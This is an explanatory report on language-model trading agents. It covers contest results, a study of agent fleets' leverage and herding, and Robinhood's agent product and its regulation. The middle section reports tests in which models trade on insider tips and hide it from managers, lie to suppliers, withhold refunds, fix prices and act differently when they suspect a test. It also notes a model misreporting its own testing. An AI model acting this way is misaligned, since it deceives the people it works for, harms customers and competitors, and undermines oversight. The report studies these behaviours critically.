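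It is less certain that the agents will come to forecast better than the market. Other people's software helps set the odds and share prices an agent has to beat, and that software also improves. If everyone can rent the same model, prices soon reflect its forecasts. A better model gives its owner an edge only if its forecasts draw on information or analysis that other traders don't have.

Other conclusions don't depend on the model. Fees will still consume the profits of an agent that trades too often, and an agent that overestimates its edge will still place ruinous stakes if it follows the Kelly criterion. A two-week contest will be no better at detecting skill in 2027 than in 2025, unless the agents become extraordinarily good.

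Trading firms may have much better evidence, but they have published little of it. The Bloomberg article describes hedge funds and banks using language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, while people usually remain involved in decisions about real money. It gives no figures for profits from models trading alone. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund based on language models, reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the same direction would have been right, and a correct earnings forecast makes no money if the share price already reflects it.

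Jim Moran, who writes the financial blog Flat Circle, argues that the same agents should do better inside a large hedge fund, with private research and faster, cheaper trading. This is plausible and fits Wang's advice to give an agent an advantage from an outside source. All 11 public contests that Moran's blog followed had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

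Public tests may also understate how much money language models can make, because people with a profitable strategy have a good reason to hide it. Rivals who copied it would reduce the profit, as happened to the published stock signals that McLean and Pontiff studied. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no trading bot with a lasting edge among those he follows. He expects that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

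## Thousands of trading agents observed for six months

Companies rarely publish detailed records of how their trading agents behave. DX Research Group, which builds experimental financial systems, is an exception. It ran two fleets of language-model agents between February and August 2026, with a gap in the spring, and published an analysis of both in September. The company was judging its own systems, and it has a commercial interest in its main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, because it makes such software. But it also reported an unflattering result, that neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices.

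### One fleet with real money, one mostly without

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, used real money throughout. People put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, and an agent traded each account for up to 21 days. At launch, DXRG (2026) announced that more than 1,500 people had deposited $6.1 million and warned that they could lose all of it. Users could write instructions, change settings, pause the agent or withdraw uninvested money, but they could not choose ordinary trades themselves.

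The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens with joke names such as POOPCOIN and no business behind them. From the seventh day, DXRG regularly eliminated the token with the lowest total value, and its holders received some of the leading token as compensation. All the agents used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen model. About every five minutes, the software sent the model the latest prices, the account's holdings and the user's wishes, and the model decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the company's earlier paper on this fleet, reports 7.5 million such decisions and about $20 million of trading. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so users paid roughly $460,000.

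The second fleet, DXAP, traded mostly with simulated money at live prices from June to August. It had 500 to 599 agents in total, depending on how the company counted them, with about 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, which follow an asset's price, have no end date and allow leverage. The simulation only loosely followed the rules of the exchange Hyperliquid. Simulated orders of any size went through at the current price, and the agents never paid or received funding, the regular payments between buyers and sellers that keep the future's price close to the asset's. About 5,000 completed orders used real money, but the company analyzed them together with the simulated ones, so the results don't show how the fleet's real-money users did.

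### Settings and screen layout

Users of the first fleet could set five sliders from 1 to 5. Agents on the lowest setting for trading activity traded in 2.8% of their decisions, and those on the highest in 16.8%. The slider for trade size had an even clearer effect, raising the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

In the second, mostly simulated fleet, each step up on a risk slider was associated with an increase of 0.425 in leverage. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. The strategies users wrote in their own words had less influence than the settings and how the software presented information.

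For example, the software showed agents a ranked list of markets. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset just inside the top three as one just outside. The third and fourth assets on such a list are often nearly identical, so this jump is good evidence that the layout itself caused the difference. Whoever designs the list can therefore steer customers' money without changing their instructions.

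Tests before the first fleet's launch produced similar effects. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Many agents then refused to trade because of the cost. In another test, the prompt gave percentages for how often agents at each activity setting should do nothing. The model treated these percentages as targets, and agents on the highest setting traded less often than those on the middle one. Removing the percentages solved the problem.

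Agents could also keep following instructions that their users had deleted. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, and was still citing it three weeks later, because the text remained in the agent's memory. A user who checked only the current instructions would not have known why the agent was making these trades.

### Five times leverage, whatever the risk

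The company sorted the second fleet's positions into six groups by asset volatility. Volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, but the median leverage was 5 in every group.

To see why this is dangerous, take two $5,000 positions, each backed by $1,000 of the owner's capital. One asset has a daily volatility of 2% and the other 10%. An exchange starts to liquidate a position when the remaining capital falls below the maintenance margin, a percentage of the position's current value. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives a range from 1.25% to 16.7%, with lower margins for assets on which the exchange allows more leverage. Suppose the margin is 1.25% for the calm asset and 5% for the volatile one. For a bet on a rising price with leverage L and maintenance margin m, Hyperliquid's formula simplifies to

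price fall that triggers liquidation = (1 ÷ L − m) ÷ (1 − m)

| | Calm asset | Volatile asset |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 2% | 10% |
| Typical daily gain or loss on $1,000 of capital | $100 | $500 |
| Price fall that triggers liquidation | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| That fall divided by daily volatility | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Capital left when liquidation starts | $51 | $211 |
| Chance of liquidation within a week | 1 in 3,000 | 55% |

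The two positions can withstand similar price falls, but the volatile asset is far more likely to fall that much. The last row assumes that prices move at random, without trends or sudden jumps. Real prices jump, so the position in the calmer asset is riskier than the table shows. If the exchange cannot close a position quickly enough, the owner can lose the remaining capital as well.

The simulation made leverage look safer than it is. It used a maintenance margin of only 0.4%, so the volatile position in the example would have stayed open until the price fell 19.7%. Under real rules, the exchange would have liquidated some positions earlier, and probably others that stayed open in the simulation.

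Even so, the company counted 205 liquidations. One combination of trading style and slider setting made up 11% of the fleet's positions but 62% of its liquidations. Its liquidation rate per position was about 13 times that of the rest of the fleet. A lower leverage limit for this combination could have prevented many of these liquidations.

European regulators already tie leverage to volatility for ordinary customers. In 2018, ESMA capped leverage on contracts for difference, which pay out the change in an asset's price in cash. The caps ranged from 30 for major currency pairs to 2 for the most volatile assets. Permanent national rules later replaced them. ESMA's *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026) warns that perpetual futures are likely to fall under these rules, whatever a seller calls them. With leverage of 2 and the same maintenance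 margin, the volatile position in the example would survive a 47% fall, and its chance of liquidation within a week would drop from 55% to about 7%.

Liquidations can also hurt other traders, because the exchange sells into a market that is already falling. In October 2025, a crash wiped out a record $19 billion of cryptocurrency bets. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) attributes the crash partly to leverage and automatic sales. If thousands of agents bought the same asset at about the same price with the same leverage, their liquidation prices would be close together. The second fleet could not show this effect, since simulated sales don't move real prices.

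### Positions that were ahead and closed at a loss

The price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within 24 hours for 2,765 (43.2%) of the second fleet's 6,400 closed positions. Almost half of these positions still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their best gain.

Nobody knows at the time that a price has reached its peak, so this may not be the terrible timing it looks like. Volatile prices often rise 3% and fall back by chance. The company could partly predict which positions would move well into profit, but its predictions of which would keep their gains were hardly better than guesses.

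A comparison with a fixed exit rule is more informative. Automatically closing each position when the price had moved 2% against the agent or 4% in its favor would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position's value. About 60% of that improvement would have come from the 205 liquidated positions, where the rule would have saved an average of about 7%.

The rule still would not have made the fleet profitable, and neither would any of the 15 others the company tried. If prices move at random, trades reach a 2% loss twice as often as a 4% gain, so the average result is zero before fees. An exit rule can limit large losses but can't make up for poor predictions.

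Automatic exits also have to work reliably. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective order because the software reached a limit on such orders and did not retry. The company recommends combining the purchase and its protection in a single order, so that an agent cannot open an unprotected position.

### Why stating the danger did not help

The company also tried making agents state how far the price was from the level at which the exchange would liquidate their position, but this did not reduce their risk.

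The worked example suggests one reason. An agent would report a distance of 19% for the calm asset and 16% for the volatile one. Both figures are correct, but they make the positions look about equally safe. The agent would have to compare the distance with the asset's volatility to see the danger, and then place a smaller order, but the software did not require it to do either.

Exit plans had the same weakness. Agents stated a stop and a target for about 83% of their positions, whether or not the software placed automatic orders to carry them out. Asking for more plans was therefore unlikely to help. When the software placed the orders, all 131 exits the company examined followed the plan.

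A hard limit could remove the problem directly. For example, the software could set

maximum leverage = 10% ÷ daily volatility

This allows leverage of 5 on the calm asset and 1 on the volatile one, so a typical day changes the owner's capital by about 10% in both cases. This kind of pre-trade control, which Knight's router lacked, would work even if the agent had forgotten or misunderstood its instructions or was following a deleted strategy.

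Instructions can still be useful. The first fleet's sliders added text to the prompt, and the trade-size slider worked very well, probably because it corresponded to a single number in the order. But a slider that makes the average purchase small can still allow an occasional huge one. The first fleet therefore also had a maximum trade size that the agent could not exceed, and the agent could not withdraw a user's money. Users could set the maximum anywhere from 5 to 100%, so it protected only those who chose a low figure.

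Another option is to screen orders after an agent has written them. In an early test, the company used the internal activity of a small language model to flag the riskiest 10% of orders. This caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, while a check that used only basic facts about the trade caught 57. The first method still missed almost two thirds of the liquidations, so it would be a poor substitute for a limit on leverage.

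### When 1,544 accounts bought the same token

On the third day of the first fleet's real-money tournament, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. The whole fleet averaged only about 600 trades an hour, counting purchases and sales of all tokens.

The agents did not communicate, but they all saw the same market data. Each purchase raised the trading volume and recent price gains that other agents saw a few minutes later, which gave them a reason to buy too. Barton and colleagues suspect that the agents' shared model and similar prompts made the rush larger, but they did not isolate the cause. People also rush into rising memecoins, and the study had no comparable group of human traders.

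The agents also sold in waves. In the largest, they made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales by different agents. Over the 21 days, the researchers counted 3,878 cases in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. That number overstates the problem, because busy periods could produce groups of ten without any imitation. Even if the fleet's sales had been spread evenly over time and across the 12 tokens, about four accounts would have sold each token in any ten minutes.

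About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it. The agents all used the same model, so these differences must have come from their settings, instructions and existing holdings. However, the 93% figure is compatible with strong herding, because it would count even a period with 100 purchases and one sale.

Buying after a price rise was not profitable. In a sample of 4,096 trades from the first fleet, returns were about 0.04 percentage points lower for each percentage point the price had already moved in the agent's direction over the previous four hours. The second fleet entered markets after sharp moves 2.5 times as often as expected from how often such opportunities arose. These positions gained nothing on average over the next four hours.

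### How the users did

Most active users of the first fleet probably lost real money. In the most successful active group Barton and colleagues identified, only 41% of users finished with a profit after fees. That group consisted of 87 people who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat.

Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. If the 41% upper limit also applies to the first group, at most about 10% of the second group made money. The specific instructions may not have caused the difference, because people who write them may also know more about trading. Some users' profits also came largely from other users' losses, since only the fleet's agents could trade the tokens during the tournament, so users could not all have outperformed one another by writing better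 instructions.

The second fleet, whose trading was mostly simulated, also lost money. Its agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for similar small traders on Hyperliquid. The median position lost 0.33% of its value, or about 1.7% of the owner's capital at five times leverage. The company compared eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents, and none made a larger profit than chance could explain. Real trades would probably have done worse because they would have moved prices against the agents.

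Replacing the model might not have helped. The company replayed 416 of the second fleet's decisions with Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their choices. Claude was more consistent when it faced the same situation again, but generating its choices cost about $204, compared with $8 for the cheaper Qwen model. The company gave all three models information it had prepared for its existing agents, so a stronger model might still do better with its own research and tools.

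## Language models that break rules to make a profit

A limit on leverage can stop an agent from taking too large a position, but not from making an illegal trade of ordinary size. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, simulated such a trade with OpenAI's GPT-4. The model bought shares on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to do either. In later tests, newer models have behaved similarly, and have also lied to suppliers and agreed to fix prices.

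### The insider tip

GPT-4 played a trading bot called Alpha that managed a firm's portfolio. Apollo wrote everything the bot saw, including messages from colleagues and pressure to perform better. One message contained a tip that company policy barred the bot from trading on. After trading, the bot had to report to its manager.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 used an insider tip and then avoided disclosing it. How often it did so depended heavily on its instructions. Some versions of the instructions encouraged profit and others strongly discouraged insider trading, while the tip and the pressure to perform stayed the same.

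*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The tip was about an unannounced merger, and the public advice was to hold the shares. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five situations, such as a threat to survival or a high risk of getting caught. With 100 runs of every combination, there were 14,000 runs with single agents and another 14,000 with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, the second recommended a strategy, and the third traded and wrote the report.

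| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason (share of those that traded) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still hid it when asked directly (share of those that hid it) | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three (share of all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |

A language model classified the reports and may have misclassified some, but the difference between single agents and teams is far too large for such errors to explain.

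Instructions to behave ethically worked much better on single agents than on teams. Under a threat to survival, about 9% of single agents with these instructions traded on the tip, hid it and kept hiding it, compared with 80% of teams. The teams often developed a shared cover story. One possible reason is that the last agent in a team receives a recommendation the other agents already support, so it may treat the decision as settled.

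### What the manager can find out

In one run, the manager asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had known about the merger beforehand. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that it had used inside information and needed "to formulate a deceptive response". It then attributed the trade to market trends and technical indicators and called the timing fortunate.

Of 100 single agents that behave like those in the study, about 35 would trade on the tip, and three of those would admit it in their reports to a manager. If the other agents reported nothing unusual, the manager would have 97 reports that look clean, and about 32 of them would be false. Asking every agent directly would expose only one of the 32. With teams of agents, about two thirds of the clean-looking reports would be false, and direct questions would expose almost none of them.

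The manager would have caught Llama by reading its private reasoning. But this reasoning is not always accurate and can be hard to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. A manager therefore also needs records that the agent does not write, such as when the tip arrived and when the agent placed the order.

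Training can make the false reports much rarer. Onyame and colleagues first trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. This cut the share of single agents that did all three things from 31% to 16%. A smaller model trained for honesty then guided each model's answers word by word, and the share fell to 6%. For teams, the share fell from 62% to 30% and then to 15%. The models lost at most about three percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A firm still could not rely on its agents' reports if 15% of its teams behaved this way.

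### Simulated vending businesses

Vending-Bench 2, a test built by the company Andon Labs, gives a model more ways to break rules. The model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. It sets prices, orders stock, deals with customers who demand refunds and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*). In a version called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

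According to its instructions, the model should do what it takes to maximize profits and "will be judged solely on" its bank account balance. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's testing, adds that in one version of Arena, the less profitable agents were threatened with shutdown.

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 earned the highest score up to that time. Anthropic's system card reports that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity and took advantage of a competitor's desperate situation. It told a customer called Bonnie that she would get a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that "every dollar counts" and, after changing its mind several times, favored keeping the money. It also told a competitor that it was coordinating prices with a third seller, at $2.50 for snacks and soda and $3.00 for water, and asked the competitor to charge similar prices.

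The table compares the conduct of several models with their performance. It draws on BusinessDay for the profits of early 2026, on Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) for the next models, and on Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Price-fixing, lies about refunds and to suppliers | $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2 |
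| Claude Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing, but less often | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Price-fixing, lies to suppliers | Less than Opus 4.7, and behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an offer to fix prices | Ahead of Fable 5 in Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lies to suppliers, broken agreements, few refunds | $11,182, a record |

Misconduct did not reliably increase profits. Fable 5 fixed prices and still finished behind GPT-5.5, which did not. If the withheld refunds were all as small as Bonnie's, they can explain only a small part of an $8,000 profit. Lying to suppliers may matter more, because negotiating a lower price this way saves money on every item in the order.

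In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to it is suggestive but not strong. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but it tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

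In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed minimum prices even after recognizing that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act. Opus 5 then broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. Over six simulated years, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

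A model can do well on Anthropic's own honesty tests and still lie in the vending tests, because the two mostly cover lies to different people. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5 scored about as well on honesty as other recent Claude models, or better, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. That audit mostly measured whether the model misled its own users. In the vending tests, the model lied mainly to suppliers, customers and competitors, to benefit the business it was running.

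### Whether the tests are fair

Critics object that the models are only playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the insider-trading test in effect instructs the model to play a bot with an elaborate persona, and asks whether a lie told in that role should count as deception. The objection is a good reason not to infer that the model has a hidden aim. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants to use a trading agent, because real deployments also start with a prompt that gives the model a role and a goal.

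Shkolnikov extends the objection with a system that flips two coins. The first decides whether it trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it, but it plainly isn't trying to mislead anyone. To rule out such explanations, researchers would have to check whether a model prefers false statements only when they protect its gains. A model that also confesses to trades it never made is unreliable rather than deceptive. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of models, some behavior that looked deceptive had no deceptive mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

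The paper accepts that deceptive behavior can do harm whatever causes it. A manager with 32 false reports has the same problem either way. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since a firm can rewrite a bad instruction, but a tendency the model learned in training may return with the next prompt.

The instructions clearly have some effect. In the insider-trading test, 60% of single agents with "ruthless" instructions traded on the tip, hid that they had done so and kept hiding it, about twice the average for all four sets of instructions. Anthropic was not certain how much the wording of the Vending-Bench prompt had contributed to the model's behavior, but it advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximize one narrow measure of success.

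But the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 competed in the same simulation and only one of them fixed prices. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect. It may also have had more training in refusing fraud, which Anthropic's audit tests for.

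An owner who asks for maximum profit is not usually asking for illegal acts. A human manager given the same instruction would be expected to obey the law, and Fable 5 could state what the law prohibited. Obeying the owner is also a poor excuse in the insider-trading test, because the agent deceived the person it worked for.

It is harder to know how much the models' behavior changes when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the newer Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models about individual test conversations, Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of them and Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5%. In Apollo's tests, early versions of Opus 4.6 talked about being tested so often that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

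A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because no real person can get hurt. The vending simulations provide some evidence of worse behavior, since Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Real businesses might therefore see less of this behavior than Andon Labs did. More realistic tests could help settle the question. The institute used new methods to make its tests of Mythos 5 more convincing, and in the main one the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. It also didn't misbehave, but that test was about sabotaging AI safety research rather than making money.

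Language models are sometimes dishonest in ordinary work too. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher includes a case where the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another where it said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. Neither case involved profit, but both concern the kind of report supervisors rely on.

### In a real firm

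A real trading firm would have evidence that the manager in the simulation lacked. If an employee sends an agent a tip, the firm can keep a record of the message and when it was sent, which is often impossible when one person tips off another in person. Many firms also keep a restricted list of companies they have inside information about. Software can block every order in those companies' shares without relying on the agent's explanation. The block fails if the agent receives the tip before the company is on the list, so the firm also has to screen what its agents read.

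Exchanges and regulators also look for suspicious trades, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that execute trades to report suspected insider dealing. Trading records alone are weak evidence that a single purchase was based on inside information. Suppose an agent makes 500 purchases a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming just before a merger announcement by luck. The agent would make at least one such purchase in about 39% of years, but three or more in only 1.4%. Monitoring trades is therefore better at catching an agent that uses tips repeatedly than one that uses a tip once.

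Lies to suppliers and customers do not appear in trading records. To find them, a firm has to compare its agent's messages with other facts. In the vending business, an accountant could match promised refunds with payments and find that Bonnie had not received hers. An invented quote from a rival supplier is harder to catch, but the firm could require the agent to attach any quote it cites.

Price-fixing by email would be easier to prosecute than collusion learned by trial and error, because the emails record the agreement that prosecutors must prove under the Sherman Act. A firm could be liable even if its agent broke the agreement the next day.

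If an agent uses inside information to buy 1,000 shares at $40 just before a merger lifts the price to $50, the sellers miss a total gain of $10,000, though some would have sold to another buyer anyway. A market maker that took enough such losses would charge everyone more to trade. The firm using the agent would keep the profit at first, but could later face fines and legal costs for a trade the agent's manager knew nothing about.

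If sellers agree to charge $2.50 for a soda that would otherwise cost $2.00, and all of them do, customers pay $500 more for every 1,000 cans. Opus 5 broke its price agreements by secretly charging less, which cheated its competitors but gave its customers a lower price.

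## Robinhood's trading agents for ordinary customers

In September 2026 Robinhood, an American online broker with about 29 million customers, announced language-model agents that customers can set up in its app to trade with their savings. One of the models on offer is Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes fixed prices in the vending simulations. An agent owner's loss will usually be far smaller than Knight's, but it is unsettled whether the broker or the model's developer must share it.

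### From outside agents to agents in the app

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, according to its announcement (Robinhood, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use other software, and can then look up prices and place orders. At first, agents could trade only shares. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrencies, according to Finder, a financial comparison site.

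The version announced on September 29 requires no technical skill. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and chooses a model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8, and an instruction could be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts reports that all customers would get access that week, but the company's own release (Robinhood, 2026) says the agents were "coming soon" to eligible American customers.

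Robinhood also announced Loops, which are standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly. An agent could, for example, look for trades overnight. In November, Finder still listed Loops as coming soon.

Customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents by late September. Finder later reported about 200,000 accounts, or 0.7% of Robinhood's customers, and said they had done more than $1.6 billion of trading. In October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Across 200,000 accounts, that is roughly $1,250 each.

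Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Asking for a share price counts as using a tool, so these may not all be trades, although Roberts describes them as transactions. If they were all trades, there would be about 900 million a month, and $1.6 billion would average less than $2 a trade.

Other companies offer similar services. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public launched its agents in March, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the financial company SoFi followed in June.

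### What the safeguards prevent

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent spends the customer's other savings | It loses everything in its own account |
| Limit on trade size | One huge order | Many smaller bad orders |
| Approval of each trade | An obvious mistake, such as the wrong company or amount | The customer approves a sensible-looking trade based on false information |
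| Alerts and an off switch | More trades after the customer notices a problem | Losses on trades the agent has already made |

The separate account is the most reliable of these safeguards, because it works even if the customer never looks at the app. A customer who deposits $1,000 and buys shares without borrowing cannot lose more than $1,000. But Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which employees had to accept before testing the in-app agent, warns that a test account with borrowed money could lose more than the initial investment. The terms for customers may differ.

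The account limits what an agent can trade, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can see the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

A limit on the size of each trade does not stop an agent from investing the whole balance badly. With a $200 limit, an agent can still put a $1,000 balance into five bad trades. The employee agreement allowed automatic tasks to run as often as once a minute, so this could take five minutes.

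Requiring the customer's approval for each trade can prevent many more mistakes, and this setting is on by default for agents in the app. Robinhood was still introducing it for outside agents in November, so some customers could not use it. An agent that needs approval cannot trade while its owner is asleep, so customers who want an agent to work unattended have to turn off the safeguard most likely to catch its mistakes.

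The off switch helps only after somebody notices a problem. Under the employee agreement, turning off the agent stopped new instructions but, unlike a kill switch, did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

### Who pays for a bad trade

Suppose a customer with $1,250 in the account turns off approval and tells the agent to buy shares in promising suppliers of AI chips. The agent uses a data service that tracks rumors on social media, finds posts claiming that a small company has won a large contract, and buys 50 shares at $12. The company denies the story, the price falls to $7, and the customer has lost $250.

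Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the whole loss. Robinhood offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but this would not help here, because the agent followed the instruction. If it had bought the wrong company, the comparison would show the mistake, but the customer would still be responsible under the terms. The employee agreement also excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allows and required disputes to go to arbitration.

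The customer could try to blame the model's developer. A customer who connects an outside agent has accepted the developer's terms. For the in-app agent, Robinhood deals with the developer, and the customer may have no contract with the developer. In either case, as in the dispute over K1, a wrong forecast would not be enough for the customer to win.

The data service also has a defense, because people really were posting the rumor. Robinhood approved such services for the employee test but did not verify their content. Whoever invented the rumor may have committed fraud, but the customer would have to find that person first.

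Insurance doesn't cover the loss either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets when a broker fails, but it does not compensate for a fall in a share's price. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) found that the terms of Robinhood and four competitors all place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

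### Whether the agent gives advice

The customer would have a better claim if the law treated the agent's choice as Robinhood's advice. According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and likens using one to asking the internet or a friend. The fuller argument in the employee agreement is that a third-party model produces the output, the customer sets the strategy, and the agent carries it out.

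This is convincing when the customer tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, because the customer made the decision. It is also fairly convincing when an outside agent chooses the shares itself, because Robinhood receives that agent's orders much as it would any other program's.

That argument is less convincing when an agent in Robinhood's app chooses the shares. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or strategy. Regulators ask whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to act. The more closely it is tailored to one person, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. The agent that employees tested used a memory of their holdings and earlier conversations to personalize its behavior. An agent that also names a company and buys its shares goes further than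 most recommendations do.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 could impose stricter duties. People who are paid to advise others on securities generally have to register and put their clients' interests first. Brokers are exempt if the advice is incidental to their main business and they receive no special payment for it. In 2019 the SEC took the view that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account does not qualify for the exemption. A customer who lets an agent trade without restrictions has handed over that kind of discretion, and the dispute is about whether Robinhood exercises it.

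There is a strong case for treating the in-app agent's own stock picks as recommendations. Robinhood's best counterargument is that it did not write the model's output. Air Canada lost with a similar argument about its chatbot, though that decision does not bind American courts. Robinhood also selects the models, supplies the tools and runs the service, so its role is much larger than a search engine's.

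Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This statement cannot remove its legal duties, because American securities law voids contract terms in which customers waive them. The Market Access Rule, for example, still applies when a customer's program sends the orders. Brokers must also supervise their own business and staff, and offering an agent to customers is part of that business, even though the agent is not an employee.

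### Questions from Congress and guidance from FINRA

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it had assessed herding and manipulated information. Last, they asked whether Congress needs to pass new laws.

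They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive technology, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have made brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from software that steers customers. Such conflicts could matter for agents, because DX Research Group found that just moving an asset up a list made agents in the fleets it studied more likely to buy it.

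The signatories asked for answers by July 31. On August 13, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public response. SEC chairman Paul Atkins may have replied privately, and the signatories, as members of the minority party, could not force him to reply. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech that was not about trading agents, Atkins praised an earlier chairman for giving electronic markets room to innovate in the 1990s. This suggests he would prefer flexibility to new restrictions.

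The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the SEC's oversight, has said more. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, including the risk that agents might act without a person checking their decisions, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use.

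In January 2026 FINRA asked firms how they were approaching agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). In its next annual report, published in December, FINRA again covered agents and urged brokers to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

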